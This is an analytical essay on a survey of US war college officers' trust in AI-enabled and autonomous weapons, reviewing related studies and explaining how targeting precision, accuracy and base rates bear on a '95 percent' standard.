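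Some officers explained how they weighed civilian deaths. One would accept them if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers. When Lushenko looked at casualties and mission success together, trust fell once civilian deaths went above 20–22, however much the technology contributed to the mission.

Precision came next among the technical features, but only its highest level clearly stood out. The margins of error for moderate precision (.56 to .63) and substantial precision (.59 to .65) overlap, so the officers may not have distinguished much between the two levels.

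Officers trusted full autonomy least and shared control, which passes back and forth between human and machine, most. Manual operation ranked between them, and its differences from both were statistically significant. This ranking is hard to explain as a demand for accountability, because manual operation gives an investigator the most obvious person to question, yet officers trusted it less than shared control.

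Autonomy mattered somewhat more for strikes. When Lushenko analyzed autonomy and purpose together, he found that combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by .12. This is probably the whole gap between a fully autonomous strike weapon and one under shared control, while the .09 is the average gap over all purposes. His wording also allows the two figures to be added, for a total loss of .21, but his baselines suggest otherwise. If strikes and shared control are the baselines in the combined analysis, the figure for full autonomy already compares a fully autonomous strike weapon with one under shared control. His other figures from the same analysis fit this reading. Trust rose by .10 or .11 for intelligence, relay and protection work under shared control, apparently compared with strikes under shared control.

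The difference between .12 and .21 is large enough to matter to anyone quoting the study. Leeper and colleagues found that published comparisons between groups of respondents could change in size, and even in direction, depending on the baseline, and combined figures like this one carry a similar risk. This figure also rests on few answers. With three forms of control and at least four purposes, roughly 70 of the 800-odd ratings at most would by chance have been about fully autonomous strike weapons, fewer than one per officer.

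Regulation raised trust by about .09. Lushenko emphasized international regulation, and one officer thought outside oversight was needed to make sure the United States complied with international law and not just its own. But average trust was .66 under American regulation and .67 under international regulation, which was not a significant difference. Officers therefore preferred some regulation to none but showed little preference about who does the regulating.

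Two of his nine predictions failed. Neither where the technology operated (on land, in the air or in space) nor which other country already had it made a real difference to trust. One officer, though, worried that if China had adopted a technology, it might also have worked out how to counter it.

Some of the smaller effects deserve less weight. Lushenko counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10 percent of the time, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. The nine features involve more than twenty comparisons with a baseline, so about two would meet that standard even if no feature had any effect. The results for maximum precision, full autonomy and civilian casualties met a standard a hundred times stricter, so chance is unlikely to explain them, but it could explain the gain of .05 for technology that protects troops.

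### The officer who wanted 95 percent

The survey also had an open question where officers could explain their ratings. One wrote that for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", they wanted "to see precision above 95 percent accuracy".

The remark first appeared in the Modern War Institute article of January 2024. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reprinted that article a week later as Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024), and the 2026 article used the remark again. All three quote the same comment by the same officer, so the repetition does not show a recurring result. The 2024 version introduced the comment as consistent with those of other respondents. That seems to refer to the general preference for precise technology, because neither the 2024 version nor the 2026 article reports a figure from anyone else or the number of officers who wrote comments.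 Lushenko used the remark as an illustration and never claimed to have found a threshold.

The 2026 article names its three levels of precision without giving percentages, but it identifies the source of the scale as *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023). Lushenko was one of that paper's four authors. The paper used the same three names in a survey of 1,008 Americans, where moderate precision meant that the AI was correct 85 percent of the time, substantial 90 percent and maximum 99 percent. If the war college survey used the same figures, which is likely but unconfirmed, no officer rated a technology described as 95 percent precise.

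On that assumption, the officer's number falls between the two higher levels, and the officer may just have picked a value in that range. Trust rose by .03 over the five percentage points from 85 to 90, and by .08 over the nine points from 90 to 99. The increase per point is only slightly steeper in the upper range, so nothing suggests that officers start to trust a weapon at 95 percent. Three widely spaced levels are enough to show that officers prefer more precision, but too few to show the minimum they would accept. Researchers could look for such a threshold by asking officers whether they would use the weapon at each of many closely spaced levels, say every percentage point from 90 to 99.

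The officer's phrase "precision above 95 percent accuracy" also conflates precision and accuracy, which measure different things. The confusion may have come from the survey, if it borrowed the definitions as well as the names from Kreps and colleagues. They described each level both by its false positives and by how often the AI was correct, which makes it easy to treat the two as the same.

None of the nine features mentioned accountability, so the officer apparently went from "fully autonomous" to "no human to hold accountable" without prompting. Human Rights Watch makes the same inference, which many military lawyers reject. Those lawyers would hold the commander who deploys the weapon responsible, and in a few years that commander could well be a graduate of one of these war colleges. The officer seems not to have thought of the commander's role that way, or perhaps doubted that the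 commander would really be held accountable.

The remark sets a minimum but leaves open whether a weapon that met it would be acceptable. Other officers would not have named any number. One expected never to trust AI fully, "no matter how good it is", but admitted it was a large part of the future. Another thought AI should not make the final decision on whether to go ahead. Raising precision from 95 to 99 percent would presumably do little to change the views of officers like these.

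### What the experiment could not test

The experiment did not vary accountability. Autonomy, the closest feature, concerns who controls the technology rather than who answers for it, and the "blank check" proposal shows that these are different matters. To measure the effect of accountability, a researcher would have to show officers two scenarios with the same weapon, precision and lack of human control, and say in only one that a named commander would face an inquiry after any wrong strike. Lushenko was studying a different question and did not do this. So full autonomy may have lowered trust because nobody would answer for the result, because officers expected the machine to make more mistakes, or for some other reason.

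The result on regulation can't stand in for a result on accountability, although the two sound close. Lushenko suggested that broad oversight might appeal to service members because it would "diffuse accountability for unintended consequences". Similarly, officers who favored congressional approval for military uses of AI gave higher trust ratings, and he thought such approval might help shield commanders from blame. This second result is weak because it was significant only at the 10 percent level and comes from comparing officers who already held different opinions. But his explanation raises the uncomfortable possibility that some officers like oversight because it makes them less likely to be blamed.

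The sample is another limitation. Lushenko called it representative of the officers attending the two colleges, but in his Modern War Institute article he described it as a convenience sample, made up of people he could reach, and said it did not represent the US military or even the Army and the Navy. Nine ratings per person give more information than one, but they still come from fewer than 100 people. His calculations allow for this by treating each officer's ratings as related. Even so, Molitor and colleagues warn that statistically significant estimates from small studies tend to be too large. The true effect of full autonomy could easily be smaller than .09, though it is much less likely to be zero.

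The published article also applies the results to a setting the officers were not asked about. It appeared in a collection on AI and the decision to go to war, and refers throughout to trust in AI for "strategic-level" decisions. But the survey scenario described Army forces using a new military technology, with a platform, a precision rating and a count of soldiers saved. It did not involve a leader deciding whether to start or end a war. Lushenko presented the same survey at the Australian National University in June 2024 under the title *Battlefield Trust for Human-Machine Teaming*, which describes the questions better.

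Lushenko defended the broader use of the results by arguing that senior officers are responsible for connecting battlefield operations to strategy and probably draw on similar considerations at every level. That is plausible, and he pointed to a study of British officers with broadly similar findings. But his own work also contains evidence that officers distinguish between battlefield and strategic decisions. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the same two colleges in the same month that varied whether AI made battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. Compared with a control group, trust fell by 18.8 percent for strategic decisions under machine oversight and by 10.5 percent under human oversight, while support for battlefield AI under machine oversight was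 about 6.5 percent higher.

This mismatch does not weaken the evidence on autonomous strike weapons, and may even strengthen it. A scenario about new technology in a land war is much closer to the decision to launch an armed drone than to a debate in the White House. The conjoint results are therefore better evidence about strike weapons than about the subject in the article's title.

### Why the precision gain does not cancel the autonomy penalty

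Full autonomy lowered trust by .09, and maximum precision raised it by .11. Although the gain from precision was larger, the study does not support the conclusion that officers would accept a weapon with no human in control if it were precise enough.

One problem is that the subtraction compares a very precise autonomous weapon with a much less precise one under shared control, because the .11 is the gain from moderate to maximum precision. A military would seldom face that choice. If engineers can build targeting software that is right 99 percent of the time, they can usually put it in a weapon that a person supervises. Both versions would then get the .11, but the fully autonomous one would still have the penalty for removing the person. Using the figure for strikes, and assuming that the effects simply add up, it would be .12 behind.

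The subtraction makes sense only if keeping a human involved would reduce precision or be impossible, for instance because the enemy is jamming the radio link. That may be true of some weapons, and supporters of autonomy often say so, but the survey did not present the choice that way.

Adding up the effects is itself a guess, because each AMCE is an average over all the other features. The .11 comes from ratings of manually operated and shared systems as well as autonomous ones, and mostly from scenarios that did not involve strikes. Precision might matter more to officers when no human is there to catch a mistake, as the officer who wanted 95 percent appears to have thought, or it might matter less if many officers reject autonomous strikes whatever the error rate. The published results cover the combination of autonomy and purpose, but not the combination needed here, autonomy and precision.

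The size of the precision gain also depends on the levels Lushenko chose. If he had stopped at substantial precision, the gain would have been .03, far smaller than the apparent harm from full autonomy. With the levels Kreps and colleagues used, a weapon already at 99 percent would have almost no precision left to gain.

A more precise weapon would normally kill fewer civilians, but the software assigned precision and civilian casualties independently, so some officers read about a weapon with maximum precision and very high civilian casualties. The .11 therefore leaves out any trust officers would gain from the lives that better precision saves. Since casualties had the largest effect in the study, the real benefit of precision could be much larger than .11. Precision might then compensate for autonomy better than the subtraction suggests, provided that it actually led to fewer deaths.

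Even an exact balance would show only that the average ratings were equal. Half the officers might trust the precise autonomous weapon completely while the other half rejected it entirely. Equal trust also would not show whether they would approve the weapon, since the officers in Lushenko's other experiment supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it.

The existing data include too few ratings of fully autonomous strike weapons with maximum precision to test that combination directly. The survey covered three levels of precision, three forms of control and at least four purposes, so at most about 25 ratings can have concerned such a weapon. A new survey of the same number of officers, limited to strike weapons and varying only precision and control, would give about 90 ratings for each combination. If it also varied whether a named commander would have to answer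 for mistakes, it would need about twice as many officers, but it could test the trade-off that the 95 percent remark implies.

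## Why a missing human lowers trust

The war college experiment showed that full autonomy lowered officers' trust, but not why. Related studies of soldiers, cadets, staff officers and civilians help separate four explanations that are easy to confuse. Most of the experiments used civilians, though, and most studies of military personnel were non-experimental.

### Four explanations and what they predict

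Officers may fear taking the blame for a machine's error. If this fear explains the distrust, the distrust should be strongest among people who could face an inquiry after a wrong strike and weak among civilians, whose careers are not at risk.

Another possibility is that officers believe killing requires a responsible person, whoever that is, as Sparrow argued in 2007. If so, we would expect them to object to autonomous killing even when the weapon is very accurate, but to care much less about an autonomous radio relay.

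Officers may also expect fewer faults to be fixed when nobody is answerable for mistakes. Someone who has to explain a mistake has a reason to find out what caused it, and without such a person, the same fault may cause another wrong strike. An officer who thinks this way might believe the error rate in a test report and still doubt that it will stay that low in use. An inspection office with the power to ground the weapon would reassure this officer even if it never punished anyone.

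People may instead distrust these weapons because they take "autonomous" to mean "unreliable" and imagine a machine that malfunctions or mistakes a bus for a tank. Accountability would then have little to do with it, and their distrust should disappear once they learn that the weapon makes no more mistakes than a person would.

Telling officers that whoever launches the weapon must answer for wrong strikes, and that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than a person, would help to distinguish these explanations.

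| Explanation | Effect of learning that the launching officer must answer | Effect of learning that the weapon makes fewer mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Officers fear being blamed | Officers trust it less | Distrust shrinks, since there is less to be blamed for |
| Killing needs a responsible person | Trust rises | Distrust remains |
| Nobody will correct mistakes | Trust rises if inquiries lead to repairs | Distrust shrinks, but may return in a long war |
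| "Autonomous" signals "unreliable" | No change | Distrust disappears |

### Expecting more mistakes

Only the explanation based on errors has direct experimental support, and that support comes from civilians. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka used a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans to compare three objections: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that it is unclear who is responsible when things go wrong, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons operated by humans. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, people disliked the weapons at first but soon leaned toward them when the scenario made the weapons less likely to hit the wrong target.

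The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann then ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Most earlier experiments had used only Americans and often made the targets terrorists, which may have inflated approval. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting risks affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

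In a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz, Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 percent when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020, *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*). If most people thought it wrong for a machine to kill whatever the result, better results should not have changed so many minds.

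But people can care about errors without assuming that autonomous weapons make more of them. In three other survey experiments, with a representative sample of Americans, a system's degree of autonomy had little effect on people's trust in its reliability. The findings are compatible if most people have no firm idea how often such weapons fail and rely on the information in the survey. In that case, the word "autonomous" makes people doubt a weapon's reliability less than the fourth explanation requires, even though information about reliability matters a great deal.

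In the war college scenarios, full autonomy also lowered officers' trust, even though each scenario stated the technology's precision separately from its autonomy. Officers therefore had no need to guess how often it would misidentify targets, though they may not have believed the stated precision or may have had other failures in mind.

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports written answers about lethal autonomous weapons from 88 soldiers, most of them American. Researchers at a US Army weapons laboratory in New Jersey surveyed them online and at training exercises between December 2023 and September 2024. The soldiers worried about malfunctions, bad weather, battery life, lost network connections and machines that could not adapt to the unexpected. A weapon that recognizes tanks very accurately could still fail in any of these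 ways.

Some soldiers also wanted a weapon to tell friend from foe correctly at least 90 percent of the time, and some of them wanted 100 percent accuracy for friendly troops and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. The war college officer's demand for 95 percent falls within this range.

In a separate questionnaire, 22 soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be in its own output before they would act on it. They wanted at least 60 percent, and on average between 70 and 80. The confidence that software reports is different from how often it is right, and Mezzacappa and colleagues urged caution because so few soldiers had answered. The answers are therefore weak evidence that soldiers ask less of a machine when a person takes the final action and may catch the error.

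### What cadets worry about

In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt asked more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy how willing they would be to deploy in a team with robots at four levels of independence. About 94 percent were willing or somewhat willing if a human operator controlled every function. About 87 percent were willing if the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself, but only 51.7 percent were willing if it could make preprogrammed decisions to use force within a set area.

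Galliott and Wyatt wrote that a majority of cadets would refuse to deploy with the fourth robot, which was fully autonomous. In their breakdown by service, 41.9 percent of navy cadets, 48.2 percent of army cadets and 50 percent of air force cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, so they form a majority only if the undecided cadets are counted with them.

The survey offers some evidence that words alone can put people off. Even the two more limited robots made some cadets hesitate, although Galliott and Wyatt noted that the descriptions fit equipment Australian forces already use, such as remotely operated gun turrets. They doubted that these cadets would really refuse to serve in a unit that had such equipment.

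The cadets also rated 13 possible risks. These are the shares who called each of the most relevant ones important:

- accuracy of targeting and identification, over 86 percent
- safety, 83 percent
- loss of human control, 75.5 percent
- accountability, 59.4 percent

Another 29.1 percent called accountability somewhat important, so hardly anyone dismissed it, but it ranked well behind accuracy and control. Galliott and Wyatt suggested that more cadets feared a system going rogue than worried about military accountability, which officers have to deal with anyway.

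This ranking of opinions is the best evidence on how future officers weigh these concerns against each other, but it cannot show what caused their reluctance. Cadets gave up nothing by calling a risk important, and could have done so for all 13. "Accountability issues" could also mean either that nobody would answer for a killing or that the cadet would. It would be better to test whether the cadets who rated accountability highly were also the ones who refused to deploy with the fully autonomous robot, since that would at least link their concern to their decision.

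American cadets seem less demanding about accuracy. In November 2023 Lushenko extended his experiment to nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities, and collected more than 4,000 ratings. He reported in his Modern War Institute article that the cadets trusted AI-enabled technology more than the war college officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly if these systems contributed a lot to the mission. Lushenko did not think the cadets were naively optimistic about the technology.

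Fear of blame could explain this difference. Cadets have never had to answer for a strike, while war college students have spent decades in a system that punishes some mistakes. But the two groups also differ in age, experience and familiarity with computers, and Lushenko did not ask them about blame. The article also leaves out the most relevant figure, how much full autonomy lowered the cadets' trust. If the drop was as large as among the officers, the cadets' tolerance for error did not extend to the absence of a human.

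Cadets' higher trust also has limits. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, started from the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. Lushenko later summarized the study's results as consistent with his finding that service members do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. The study also found that they distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

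Training may change these attitudes. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI gives the orders and humans carry them out. Lushenko said cadets could be trained to trust and support it. But training can also make cadets more appropriately skeptical of chatbots, as Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports.

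If instruction can remove the distrust, the distrust probably comes more from unfamiliarity than from a firm principle about killing. Sparrow objected to this kind of reasoning in the podcast. People who grow up with a technology may have learned that the old fears were silly, or they may have stopped noticing something worth fearing. A change in cadets' attitudes after training would not show which had happened.

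### Whether killing needs a responsible person

People often say that a human should be responsible for killing, but it is hard to tell how much that belief affects their answers about particular weapons. Ipsos polled 18,795 people for *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* and found that 61 percent opposed the weapons and 22 percent supported them. Israelis were evenly split, with 41 percent on each side, and in India supporters outnumbered opponents by 50 to 37 percent. According to Galliott and Wyatt, opponents' most common reasons were that machines should not be allowed to kill and that the weapons would be unaccountable.

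These reasons help show how opponents defend their view, but they are weaker evidence of what led them to it, since people readily give a respectable reason for a dislike they already had. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, and pollsters asked only opponents for their reasons.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) addresses principle more directly, using a newer survey that Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents gave their views on six military uses of AI, three involving lethal force and three not. In each set of three, the AI supported a human's decision in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another and acted alone in the third.

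Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support that use, but their objection was a weak predictor of their attitude to military AI in general. Favorable views of AI's benefits best predicted overall support, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy.

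This fits the belief that killing needs a responsible person, since the objection appears mainly where a machine kills by itself. But Jungherr and colleagues measured an association, and part of it is nearly true by definition, because people who say machines must never make life-and-death decisions naturally dislike a machine that makes them. The principle also requires a human to decide, which is different from requiring someone to answer for the result. A general who signed a "blank check" for an autonomous weapon would meet only the second requirement.

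In the nine-country survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggested that some people want their own side to have AI because they see it as dangerous. A general sense that AI is risky is therefore a poor measure of whether someone thinks a particular weapon is unreliable.

The war college figures suggest that officers were bothered by more than killing. If full autonomy lowered trust by .12 for strikes and .09 on average, and strikes made up a fourth or a fifth of the scenarios, it must have lowered trust by about .08 for the non-lethal jobs. That drop should have been much smaller if officers objected only to machines that kill. But the sample was small, and in one of the non-lethal jobs, some officers read that a communications relay had caused civilian deaths.

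Rosendorf and colleagues came closest to testing the demand for a responsible person directly. Telling people about command responsibility did little to change their opposition to the weapons, although the predictions in the table imply that it should have reassured those who wanted someone held responsible. The study also found only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more opposed.

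The result counts against this explanation, at least for the American public, but there are other ways to read it. A sentence about legal responsibility may not convince people that a general will ever face a court. Or they may already assume that commanders are responsible, so the sentence adds nothing. Officers know much more about how often inquiries end in punishment, and might react differently.

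In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025, 69 percent of those they invited. The officers considered whether an advanced AI could independently manage small, precisely defined operations, including giving orders to soldiers. About two-thirds added comments. Several wrote that responsibility for lethal force must always lie with a human, and some of them gave ethical and criminal-law reasons.

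The officers were told to assume that there was no legal obstacle and that other NATO members had approved something similar. Their objection was therefore more than a legal one, which makes it stronger evidence of a conviction. However, Turunen and Keinonen did not count how many officers objected or test experimentally whether the objection affected their trust. The question was also about an AI commander, and one suggestion was that an AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Whoever suggested this apparently minded an AI directing machines less than one directing soldiers.

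By 2025 opinion had shifted on another question, whether the military should restrict AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Most answers that autumn favored using AI as widely as possible, because limits would give the adversary an advantage. Turunen and Keinonen themselves noted that a commander who decides to use an AI-operated weapon has still made a decision, which is how military lawyers respond to the accountability gap.

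The British study that Lushenko cited in support of his findings is about human augmentation, meaning technology that raises people's physical or mental performance above normal. For *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (2025), Miron, Sattler and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel about nine ethical principles, one of which was transparency and accountability. A stimulant that keeps a pilot awake raises questions of accountability, but the pilot still chooses the target. The study therefore cannot show why officers distrust a weapon that chooses targets itself.

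### Whether officers fear the blame

Officers have good reason to fear blame for what an autonomous weapon does, because the public mostly holds them responsible. In 2015, James Igoe Walsh ran a survey experiment on attacks that went wrong. Respondents still held political and military leaders accountable when the weapon was autonomous, and they also blamed its designers and programmers.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka reached a similar result in *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019). They asked Americans to judge a military strike that killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the weapon was. As autonomy increased, people approved of the strike less and thought it less ethical, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much.

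In the three American experiments on autonomy and reliability, the more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. The two findings conflict, perhaps because the scenarios were worded differently. An operator who merely stands by while a machine attacks is easier to excuse than one whom the story presents as part of the strike. Blame may not always stay with the person nearest the weapon, but in Walsh's experiment some blame remained, and a commander could expect a share of it.

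These experiments measured what civilians think of officers, not what officers themselves fear. An officer's fear would have to come from expecting an unfair share of the blame. An officer who believed that nobody would answer for an autonomous weapon would have no blame to fear from launching it, and might even prefer it. Fear of blame is therefore a poor explanation for the war college officer's 95 percent remark, because the officer complained that there was nobody to blame. That complaint is closer to wanting a responsible person or expecting mistakes to continue.

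What reassures officers might be better evidence for the fear. Lushenko reasonably infers that congressional approval might shield commanders, but the officers did not say so. Those who favored such approval may have trusted the technology more because they respect civilian control of the military or think Congress would stop the worst ideas.

Lushenko said in the podcast that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their superiors describe AI as decisive. A commander who publicly supports a weapon but privately distrusts it may well worry about being blamed if it later kills civilians. That would make fear of blame more likely among the senior officers who buy and launch the weapons than among cadets. This is conjecture, and a survey would have trouble confirming it, since few officers would want to admit that their careers influence their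 judgment of a weapon. An experiment could avoid this problem by telling some officers that the launching officer will answer for errors and others that the defense secretary will, then comparing their trust.

### Whether anyone would correct the mistakes

None of these studies tested whether people distrust autonomous weapons because they expect mistakes to go uncorrected, but the idea fits what military people ask for. The soldiers in Mezzacappa and colleagues' survey wanted to know a system's past success and failure rates on similar missions. They wanted commanders to have test results from disinterested third parties. Most of all, they valued the word of other soldiers who had used the system in difficult conditions. They also wanted an emergency stop so that someone could prevent harm while the weapon was operating.

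Many of the Finnish officers set similar conditions. They would rely on an AI's picture of the battlefield if the system had been thoroughly tested, had performed well in practice and worked in a way they could understand. The war college officers' preference for regulated technology is harder to interpret, because an outside regulator might correct errors but might also share the blame.

A request for test data could also reflect simple doubts about reliability. Only a study over time could separate the two explanations, because people who expect no corrections should lose trust faster after an error that no one investigates. Surveys that ask each person about hypothetical weapons on a single day cannot detect this. Lushenko cites a review of earlier research which found that high initial trust in AI tends to erode as the system makes errors. A test should start from that finding, but the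 researcher would also have to vary whether someone investigated and fixed the error.

The Army laboratory has data that could begin to answer the question. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events at which a total of 114 soldiers planned with, watched or used armed robots and drones. In one event, 18 soldiers dropped training rounds from a drone onto fixed targets, in three groups whose drones varied in how well they performed. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Soldiers rated their trust before and after training and again after using the drone, so the ratings should show how failure affects trust, but with about six soldiers in each group, only a very large effect would be visible.

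The laboratory also had trouble measuring trust. Its researchers wrote a new questionnaire because the existing ones came mostly from civilians or young personnel with little experience of soldiering. They then used statistics to group the answers into four clusters. The first concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, the second whether it was dangerous or negligent, and the third how it compared with a human soldier. The fourth contained positive statements about trust, but the answers went in the opposite direction from what was expected. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some confusing questions asked two things at once.

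A single question about trust, like the one the war college officers answered, avoids confusing wording but may still combine several judgments. An officer can give an autonomous weapon a 2 out of 5 because it might break, because it might kill the wrong person, or because it is not a comrade the officer can ask for reasons.

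## What 95 percent precision means and how it could be tested

The war college officer who asked for 95 percent conflated precision and accuracy. The two can be the same on a road full of enemy tanks, but on a road full of ordinary traffic, software can be 95 percent accurate while about five in six of the vehicles it labels as targets are something else. Anyone applying the officer's standard to a weapon would have to decide which measurement it refers to, where the weapon must meet it, and how much testing would prove that it does.

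### Four counts and the scores they give

Suppose a drone's software classifies 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are enemy tanks and the rest are cars, buses and farm trucks. Testers who know what each vehicle is can sort the software's answers into four categories.

| | Really a target | Really not a target |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled a target | 95 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) |
| Labeled a non-target | 5 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) |

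The usual scores are all fractions of these counts.

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real targets that the software finds: 95 of 100, or 95 percent.
- Specificity is the share of non-targets that it leaves alone: 9,405 of 9,900, or 95 percent.
- Accuracy is the share of all its labels that are correct: 9,500 of 10,000, or 95 percent.
- Precision is the share of the objects it labels as targets that really are targets: 95 of 590, or 16 percent.

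An autonomous weapon attacks what it labels a target, so precision is the score closest to what the officer seems to have wanted. Accuracy is the least useful of the four scores, because software that never labeled anything a target would still be right about 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles, an accuracy of 99 percent.

*Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023) warned Army readers about this with an example of 90 tanks and 10 self-propelled guns. A program that calls everything a tank is 90 percent accurate. So is a program that correctly identifies 80 of the tanks and all 10 guns, but only the second can find the guns, which may be what the commander most wants to hit. However, the study also calls software that finds nine out of ten enemy tanks "90 percent accurate", when that figure is its sensitivity. The Army War College published the study eight months before the survey, so the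 officer was not the only person there to mix up the terms.

Soldiers also use "precision" to mean how close a munition lands to its aim point. The standard measure is the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the rounds should land. The missiles that struck the school in Minab seem to have been very precise in this sense. If a building is wrongly labeled as a target, better guidance can't correct the label and makes a hit on that building more likely.

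### Why the share of real targets matters

The 16 percent comes mostly from the rarity of tanks in the example. The calculation follows Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that something is true after a test says it is. Call the share of real targets among all the objects the base rate. The software correctly flags a share of all objects equal to the sensitivity times the base rate. It wrongly flags a share equal to the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity, times the share of non-targets. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

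precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If half the objects are targets, the precision of the software above is .475 ÷ (.475 + .025), or 95 percent. If one in a hundred is a target, its precision is .0095 ÷ (.0095 + .0495), or 16 percent, even though its error rates are the same.

| Share of real targets | Precision with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity | Specificity needed for 95 percent precision |
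|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 68 percent | 99.4 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 16 percent | 99.95 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 percent | 99.995 percent |

The last column keeps sensitivity at 95 percent, so the software still finds 95 of the 100 tanks among 10,000 vehicles. For 95 percent of its labels to be right, it can produce only five false positives. It had 495, so its makers would have to remove about 99 percent of them. Finding more tanks would hardly help, because even if the software found all 100, its precision would rise only from 16 to 17 percent.

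Recognition software usually gives each object a score and labels it a target if the score passes a threshold. Engineers can raise precision just by raising this threshold, which reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more targets. If it found only 38 of 100 tanks and made two false alarms, it would be 95 percent precise. A weapon could therefore meet the officer's demand while missing most of the enemy's tanks, and the Army might not want to buy it.

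Commanders can also raise precision by choosing where to use the weapon. A drone that is 95 percent precise over a front-line road where half the vehicles are tanks would be wrong five times out of six over a highway where very few are. An investigator could therefore reasonably ask the officer who picked the area what share of the vehicles there were likely to be military.

### The Patriot in 2003

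The US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because of the way it was flying. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The board also criticized the software's criteria for such missiles as too broad because they covered many types from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq.

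On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after soldiers mistook his Hornet for an Iraqi missile. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar first, hurting nobody.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in a 2005 report. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed at least eight of them, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Counting the nine missiles as correct identifications and the two aircraft as errors gives a precision of 82 percent, well short of the officer's number, although eleven engagements are too few to put much confidence in the figure. Yet if even half of those sorties passed within view of a Patriot radar, the system did not fire on about 99.99 percent of the friendly flights it could have shot at. The board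 noted that with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

The Tornado case involved an extremely low base rate. Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so almost anything the software classified as a missile launched by an Iraqi aircraft was bound to be something else. A test range with plenty of simulated enemy missiles would not have shown how often that classification would be wrong in a war where no such missiles were fired.

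### Five percent of a thousand strikes

If an autonomous weapon is 95 percent precise and every munition lands where it should, about 50 of every 1,000 strikes will hit the wrong target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. People validated the software's labels, so this figure indicates the pace of modern bombing, not the number of errors. At that pace, a weapon that met the officer's standard would make about 50 wrong attacks in a day. Reporters put the error rate of Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, at about 10 percent, which would mean about 100 wrong attacks in 1,000 strikes.

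The US campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). At 95 percent precision, that would mean 15 to 25 wrong strikes a day. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reported that the Trump administration had counted 11,000 targets struck by the campaign's 32nd day. At the same precision, 550 of those strikes would have been wrong.

If errors were independent, 1,000 strikes at 95 percent precision would usually include between about 37 and 63 wrong ones. But software errors tend to come in groups, because a program that mistakes one model of bus for a missile launcher will probably do it again whenever that bus appears. A weapon with an average error rate of 5 percent could do much better than that for a month and then wrongly attack the same kind of vehicle twenty times in an afternoon.

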